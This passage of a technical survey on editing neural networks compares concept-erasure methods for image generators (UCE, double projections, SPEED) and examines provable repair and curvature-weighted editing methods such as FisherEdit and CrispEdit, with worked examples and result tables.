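Gandikota and colleagues erased ten object classes one at a time, without listing any concepts to keep. On average, a standard image classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%, and its accuracy on the other nine classes rose from 78.2% to 79.8%. With fine-tuning instead, the classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, and its accuracy on the other classes fell to 63.2%.

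Zhang and colleagues compared UCE with double projections on the same ten classes and also erased five painters' styles. For styles, they picked the best label using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. The last two columns show how many percentage points of accuracy the other classes lost.

| | Erased concept recognised, original | UCE | Double projections | Loss on others, UCE | Loss on others, double projections |
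|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85.9% | 7.8% | 0.8% | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| Objects, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 86.0% | 10.5% | 0.7% | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| Objects, FLUX | 90.6% | 23.9% | 1.0% | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Styles, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.5% | 14.5% | 11.7% | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Both methods used the same single replacement for each object, such as "box" for "cassette player", so these results test only the second projection. In a separate test of the first projection on FLUX, the classifier still detected a church in 12% of pictures when the replacement was "factory", but in 3% when the safe concepts were "tower" and "factory".

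UCE's weaker erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes mostly from two classes, golf ball (56%) and cassette player (12%). Without them, the averages are 1.3% for UCE and 0.8% for double projections. UCE's published code edits only the last token of a phrase, so "golf ball" in effect becomes "golf sphere", and the model still draws golf balls. Editing every token reduced recognition of the cassette player to 2%, the same as with double projections. (The paper's appendix attributes this result to the golf ball, but the numbers match the cassette player.)

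The difference in preservation is harder to attribute to the code. Even when every token was edited, erasing the cassette player lowered scores on the other classes by 16.2 points with UCE and 3.3 points with double projections.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining loss for kept concepts, which the theorem seems to rule out, to the text encoder. The encoder adds information about each token's position and then mixes the tokens through self-attention, so the embedding at "church" in "An image of church" differs from the one on the editor's list and can fall outside the protected span.

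On FLUX, they edited the embedding layer at the start of the text encoder, before either of these steps. Most erasure methods were designed for and tested on Stable Diffusion 1.x, as *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) points out, so the low losses on this newer model are encouraging. But preservation wasn't exact. LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look and is zero for identical ones, averaged 0.058 for pictures of kept concepts after double projections and 0.118 after UCE, so some of the vectors behind those pictures must have changed.

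### Testing what should have stayed the same

A model that produces only noise would pass any test of whether it still draws the erased concept. Researchers therefore also test concepts that should have survived, using three kinds of measurement:

- Image classifiers check whether a kept object or person is still recognisable.
- The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt.
- LPIPS compares pairs of pictures, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares whole sets of pictures. Lower is better for both.

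A low score on the erased concept's own prompt may also not mean the concept is gone. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) and other work have found that models can often still generate erased concepts from other inputs.

In the original paper, UCE erased up to 1,000 artists at once. With 100 erased, the CLIP score on ordinary captions was 30.1, close to the unedited model's 31.3. With 500 erased, it fell to 21.1, and FID rose from 14.5 to 72.4. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model must retain a critical mass of artists to preserve its general abilities. The test can't confirm this, because each artist they added to the erasure list came off the list of artists to keep.

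Li and colleagues kept the second list fixed at 100 celebrities and erased up to 100 others at once. Their own method, SPEED, uses a null-space projection, fills its list with the concepts that the edit would disturb most, and keeps the outputs for the empty prompt and the start token unchanged. Before editing, an automatic detector recognised the celebrities on the second list in 89.7% of pictures.

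| Celebrities erased | UCE, erased recognised | UCE, kept recognised | SPEED, erased recognised | SPEED, kept recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 71.2% | 1.8% | 89.1% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 31.9% | 3.5% | 88.5% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 20.9% | 5.9% | 85.5% |

UCE did better than SPEED on the erased celebrities themselves, but it did more damage to the model's other output, and that damage extended beyond faces. With 100 celebrities erased, the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 26.5 to 13.5 with UCE, but only to 26.2 with SPEED.

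SPEED damages other concepts when erasure requests arrive one at a time. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, erased 100 celebrities in sequence. Recognition of the celebrities meant to be kept, measured with a different judge, fell from 70.6% to 54.4% with SPEED and to zero with UCE. Pictures of unrelated scenes also deteriorated badly under both methods.

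Wu and colleagues trace part of this damage to the shared replacement. Every edit redirects a celebrity to "person", but no edit protects the output for "person", so it can move, as the output for (0, 1) did in the 2×2 example. Adding the "person" embedding to SPEED's exact constraints lowered the FID on unrelated scenes from 107.2 to 48.6. They also kept each edit away from the output directions that earlier edits used most, which lowered the FID only slightly further, to 46.2.

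They also measured the accumulated change in the outputs of W_v. For unrelated prompts, this change ended up slightly smaller with UCE than with their own method, although UCE's pictures were far worse. One possible reason is that UCE also edits W_k, which affects the attention weights, and measuring only the outputs of W_v misses this effect. The nonlinear denoising steps may also amplify some changes much more than others of the same size. In either case, a small change in the outputs of one linear layer didn't mean that the pictures were preserved.

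## Provable repair and curvature-weighted edits: guarantees that include later layers

Two kinds of method account for the later layers. Provable repair includes them exactly and guarantees the output on a stated set of inputs, but so far researchers have used it on image classifiers and small control networks. Curvature-weighted editing only estimates how later layers respond to small changes, so it works on language models but gives no exact guarantee.

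### Why a single layer is hard to repair

In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) look for the smallest change to one layer that makes the network produce a required output, such as the correct label for a misclassified photograph. In an ordinary ReLU network this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. It is difficult because each weight affects both how strongly a unit responds and which inputs switch the unit on.

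For positive inputs x, their example network computes

y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

Doubling the weight in the second unit turns it into ReLU(2x − 1), which responds more strongly but also switches on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1. A network with many units has a huge number of on/off combinations, and a solver may have to search through them.

### The decoupled network

Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two effects by making two copies of the network. The activation channel keeps the original weights and determines which units are on. The value channel computes the output, using the activation channel's on/off pattern instead of its own. "Value" here means any number in this second copy, not just the output of an edited matrix. Before the repair, both channels have the same weights, so this decoupled network gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

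The repair changes one layer of the value channel. For a given input, this leaves the on/off pattern fixed, so every later step is linear and the output depends linearly on the change.

In the example, y is −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. Suppose it should be between −1 and −0.8 at the first point, and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. Let a and b be the changes to the weights of the two units, and c the change to the second unit's constant. Only the first unit is on at x = 0.5, while both are on at x = 1.5, so

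y(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5a

y(1.5) = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

The requirements are now linear inequalities. A linear program, which minimises a linear cost under such inequalities, finds the solution with the smallest total change: a = 0.6, b = 1.13 and c = 0. The outputs become −0.8 and −0.2, as required.

The same weights would fail in the original network, because its second unit would switch on at x = 0.47 and make y(0.5) equal to −0.73. The decoupled network avoids this because its second unit still switches on at x = 1, but the unit then starts at 1.13 instead of zero. The network's output therefore jumps from −1.6 to −0.47 at x = 1, so it has no Lipschitz constant.

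Fixing the on/off pattern also rules out some edits. In the 2×2 example from the first section, the later unit is off for the key (1, 0). The plain rank-one update switches it on, but no change to W in the value channel can, because the activation channel keeps it off. The linear program for this repair would therefore have no solution.

The method also works with smooth activation functions. For these, the value channel replaces each function with its tangent at the point computed by the activation channel, so the output is still linear in the edit.

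### Repairing whole regions

For a finite list of inputs, you can check a repair by running the network on each one. The linear program is still useful because it finds the smallest change to the layer that makes the repair, or proves that no such change exists. A guarantee for a whole region covers infinitely many inputs, which no test could do.

Suppose y must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. Editing the value channel doesn't move the point x = 1 where the second unit switches on, so the repaired network is linear on each side of it. A straight line stays within two limits if both its ends do, so it is enough to check the ends of both pieces, including x = 1 from each side. Reducing the first unit's weight by 0.2 meets the requirement.

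In higher dimensions, the method divides the region into pieces on which the network is linear and checks their corners. This requires piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the region's dimension, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired only lines and flat two-dimensional slices.

They tested the method on three networks. The last column shows the loss of accuracy on other inputs, in percentage points.

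| Network | Parameters | Repaired inputs | Time | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, photographs | 727,626 | 752 images | 8.5 minutes | 5.3 |
| Digit classifier | 88,010 | 100 lines | 10.9 minutes | 2.4 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,350 | 10 two-dimensional slices | 21 seconds | 0 |

Before repair, SqueezeNet classified 18.6% of the 752 images correctly. When the specification included all 752, the method could repair seven of ten layers. It proved that two others had no solution and ran out of time on the last. The table shows the layer whose repair lost the least accuracy, chosen using the same images used to measure that loss. Fine-tuning all the weights also made the network classify every image correctly, but it lost 13.4 to 15.4 points of accuracy.

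Each line in the digit test ran from a clean image to a foggy version of it, so the repair covered every amount of fog in between. Provable repair raised accuracy on new foggy images by 42.9 points. The better of two fine-tuning runs raised it by 60.0 points, lost 3.2 points on clean images and took under two seconds. However, only provable repair guaranteed the correct label along every line.

In the aircraft network, the original safety rule covered a five-dimensional region, too large for the method to divide into linear pieces. The repair guaranteed the rule only on the ten slices. Another 5,466 inputs that had violated the rule before the repair were outside the guarantee, and 290 of them still violated it afterward.

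### Keeping the original architecture

A decoupled network needs a second set of weights for the repaired layer and extra computation for every input. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) avoids both by adding constraints to the linear program that fix whether each unit is on or off for the inputs under repair.

In the example above, the second unit must stay off at x = 0.5, which adds the condition 0.5(1 + b) − 1 + c ≤ 0. If only a, b and c may change, the smallest solution is now a = 0.6, b = 1.2 and c = −0.1. The total change rises from 1.73 to 1.9, but the result is an ordinary network without a jump. Tao and colleagues also let the constants in later layers change, which can make a repair smaller. Here, lowering the output by 0.3 and raising b by 0.73 would be enough.

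These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the program can fail even when a repair exists with a different on/off pattern. To repair a region, the method first changes the weights so that the network is linear across the whole region, then corrects the region's corners. Correcting the corners alone isn't enough, because the output can still break the limit between them. In one of the paper's examples, the output had to stay below 0.4 between x = 1.5 and x = 3. It was below 0.4 at both ends but reached 0.53 at x = 2.

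Tao and colleagues repaired large image classifiers, including VGG19 and ResNet152. Their method needs activation functions with exactly linear parts, but most current language models use smooth ones such as GELU and SwiGLU.

Nawas, Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, worked at a larger scale by editing only the final layer. That layer is linear and its largest output gives the label, so the calculation doesn't have to account for later layers. The full linear program still ran out of memory beyond 700 images, so they changed only the weights for labels that occur in the repair set and required the correct label to beat the highest original score. This cut the time for 700 images from 28,115 seconds to 261.

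The largest model in the main test was ViT-L/32, which has about 300 million parameters. Nawas and colleagues repaired its labels for 10,000 weather-damaged images in 52 minutes. Accuracy fell by 0.02 points on ordinary images and rose by 31.7 points on similar damaged images. The 10,000 images were altered versions of only 100 photographs. The same method lost 11.3 points when it repaired 2,000 images on ResNet152, and Nawas and colleagues leave the reason open.

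### FisherEdit: weighting each weight by its effect

FisherEdit, the method that Yang and colleagues proposed after their tests of AlphaEdit's projector, estimates how much an edit changes the model's predictions. Let p_W be the predictions before an edit D and p_W+D those after it. Their average Kullback–Leibler divergence over ordinary texts has its minimum, zero, at D = 0. Its first derivative vanishes there, so

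average KL(p_W ‖ p_W+D) ≈ ½ uᵀFu

where u lists all the entries of D. F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of an answer with respect to the edited weights. The answers in this average are weighted by the model's own probabilities. Backpropagation computes g through all the later layers, including attention and normalisation, so F reflects their combined effect.

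For one edited matrix in Llama 3 8B, F would have about 59 million rows and columns. Yang and colleagues keep only its diagonal, which gives each weight D_ij its own importance F_ij. The penalty becomes ½ Σ F_ij D_ij², and FisherEdit minimises

‖DK₁ − R‖² + ‖DKₚ‖² + λ Σ F_ij D_ij²

The first two terms are the same as in AlphaEdit without its projector. Each row of D has a separate solution,

dᵢ = rᵢK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ + λFᵢ)⁻¹

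where rᵢ is the i-th row of R and Fᵢ is a diagonal matrix of that row's importances.

Suppose a row has two weights with importances 1 and 9, the key is (1, 1), and the row's output must rise by 1. With a very small λ, FisherEdit raises the weights by 0.9 and 0.1, for an estimated penalty of 0.45. The plain rank-one update raises both by 0.5, for an estimated penalty of 1.25.

The diagonal omits interactions between weight changes. If the later layers depend only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect, but the diagonal penalises it as heavily as raising both. The derivation also requires the importances to be estimated from the model's own predicted probabilities, but Yang and colleagues use the correct answers to 1,000 MMLU questions.

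A more basic limit is that the expansion holds only near D = 0. In the 2×2 example, the later unit is off for the key (0.6, 0.8), so small changes to W don't affect its activation. If the output depended only on this unit, the expansion would predict no change for that key. But the plain rank-one update raises the unit's activation from 0 to 0.9. Smooth activation functions make such transitions less abrupt, but the estimate still becomes less reliable as edits grow.

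The penalty also applies to each batch separately, so it doesn't directly limit the total change over many batches. The importances stayed fairly stable, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 between their values before and after 1,000 edits. Recomputing them after every batch didn't improve the results.

### FisherEdit against AlphaEdit

In the main comparison, a single run of about 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, FisherEdit had 75.68% specificity and AlphaEdit 73.25%, with almost the same efficacy (99.90% and 99.79%). When Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random orders of the edits, the gap in specificity nearly disappeared.

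| Llama 3 8B, average of three runs | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.69% | 90.17% | 73.75% |
| FisherEdit | 99.79% | 92.68% | 73.91% |

Weakening the size penalty alone had already brought AlphaEdit to 74.95%. The evidence that FisherEdit generalises better is stronger. On Qwen2.5 7B, 71.08% of its edits carried over to rewordings, compared with 65.79% for AlphaEdit at its best setting.

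The importance estimates seem to contain useful information. Replacing them with random numbers lowered all three scores on Llama 3, and generalisation fell to 85.74%.

FisherEdit took 17.7 minutes to prepare, compared with 10.8 hours for AlphaEdit, but each batch of 100 edits took about 9% longer. Each batch also needs more computation as stored keys from earlier edits accumulate. With ten times as many keys, the row-by-row solution needs at least a hundred times as much computation, so 10,000 edits would be much harder than the 1,000 tested.

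### CrispEdit: edits in directions of low curvature

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) approximates the same kind of matrix differently. It aims to teach the model the new facts while keeping its loss on ordinary text almost constant. A second-order expansion of that loss would normally contain a first-order term, because training rarely ends exactly at a minimum. *CrispEdit* removes this term by measuring change with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the linear part of the loss.

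What remains is the Gauss–Newton matrix. For a language model trained to predict the next token, this equals the Fisher matrix. Ikram and colleagues approximate it for each edited layer as

F ≈ C ⊗ S

C is the second-moment matrix of the keys, as in ROME. S is the corresponding matrix for gradients at the layer's output, so it measures how strongly predictions change when the value moves in each direction. The Kronecker product ⊗ pairs each key direction with each value direction. If an eigenvector of C has eigenvalue α and an eigenvector of S has eigenvalue β, the curvature for that pair is αβ.

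MEMIT and AlphaEdit account only for α. CrispEdit also uses β, so it can change the values of common keys if the later layers hardly react to the change, because a small β then offsets a large α. At each training step, it removes the parts of the gradient with high combined curvature. This projection comes from a formula, but gradient descent trains the weights of five layers, so CrispEdit is not a closed-form edit.

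Ikram and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit's exact null space lies inside the null space of the Gauss–Newton matrix for the same layer and data, since an edit that changes no preserved value can't change the loss. They conclude that AlphaEdit is needlessly restrictive. But AlphaEdit's theorem holds for edits of any size, while in the additional directions only the second-order estimate of the change in loss is zero, so a large edit can still change the output.

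A small experiment supports including the later layers. Ikram and colleagues trained an image network on handwritten digits, then taught it to classify clothing while trying to preserve its accuracy on digits. Projections based on the Gauss–Newton matrix or its approximation worked nearly as well as one based on exact second derivatives. A projection based only on layer inputs, as in Adam-NSCL, did worse. With exact second derivatives, they recomputed the projection whenever the parameters had moved by more than 25%, because the estimate is accurate only near the parameters where it was computed.

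They then made 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct and had another language model judge the edited model's freely generated answers. The table shows efficacy with and without a question-answering context in the prompt. GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, measures how the ZsRE edits affected general ability.

| | ZsRE, with / without context | CounterFact, with / without context | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
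| Unedited | 2.1% / 2.9% | 1.2% / 0.3% | 73.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% / 48.1% | 74.9% / 50.5% | 45.5% |
| CrispEdit, all edits together | 80.5% / 57.4% | 79.4% / 38.4% | 76.0% |
| CrispEdit, in sequence | 71.1% / 72.8% | 66.5% / 39.1% | 74.0% |

CrispEdit preserved general ability much better, but its edits were not always more successful. Without the context, AlphaEdit was ahead on CounterFact, and on a third dataset, WikiBigEdit, it led by 73.9% to 28.4%. The sequential version of CrispEdit is the fairer comparison, and it was less successful than AlphaEdit on CounterFact with or without the context. The main results also have no specificity score, so they don't show what happened to neighbouring facts.

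The model's MMLU score fell from 69.5% to 52.7% after AlphaEdit made the ZsRE edits, whereas Suresh and Hariharan had found almost no loss after 3,000 AlphaEdit edits. Differences in the data or settings may have contributed to AlphaEdit's poor results here. With the curvature computed in advance, CrispEdit took about four minutes to make the ZsRE edits, or 44 minutes when it made them in sequence, while AlphaEdit took more than seven hours.

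### Promises, inputs and costs

| Method | What it promises | For which inputs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled repair | The required output, exactly | Listed points, or regions in piecewise-linear networks | A second channel and a large linear program |
| Tao and colleagues | The required output, exactly | Listed points and regions | May miss possible repairs |
| Nawas and colleagues | The correct label, exactly | Listed images | Can edit only the final layer |
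| FisherEdit | A small estimated change in predictions | An average over sample texts | Grows with the number of earlier edits |
| CrispEdit | A small estimated rise in loss | An average over sample texts | Needs gradient-based training |

Point repair could in principle guarantee that "Glasgow" is the most probable next token after a particular prompt, which ROME's theorem can't. But editing one matrix in Llama 3 8B would give the linear program about 59 million variables, compared with about 20,500 in the largest repair of ViT-L/32. The guarantee would also cover only that exact prompt. Each rewording would need its own constraints, as would each neighbouring fact the editor wanted to protect.
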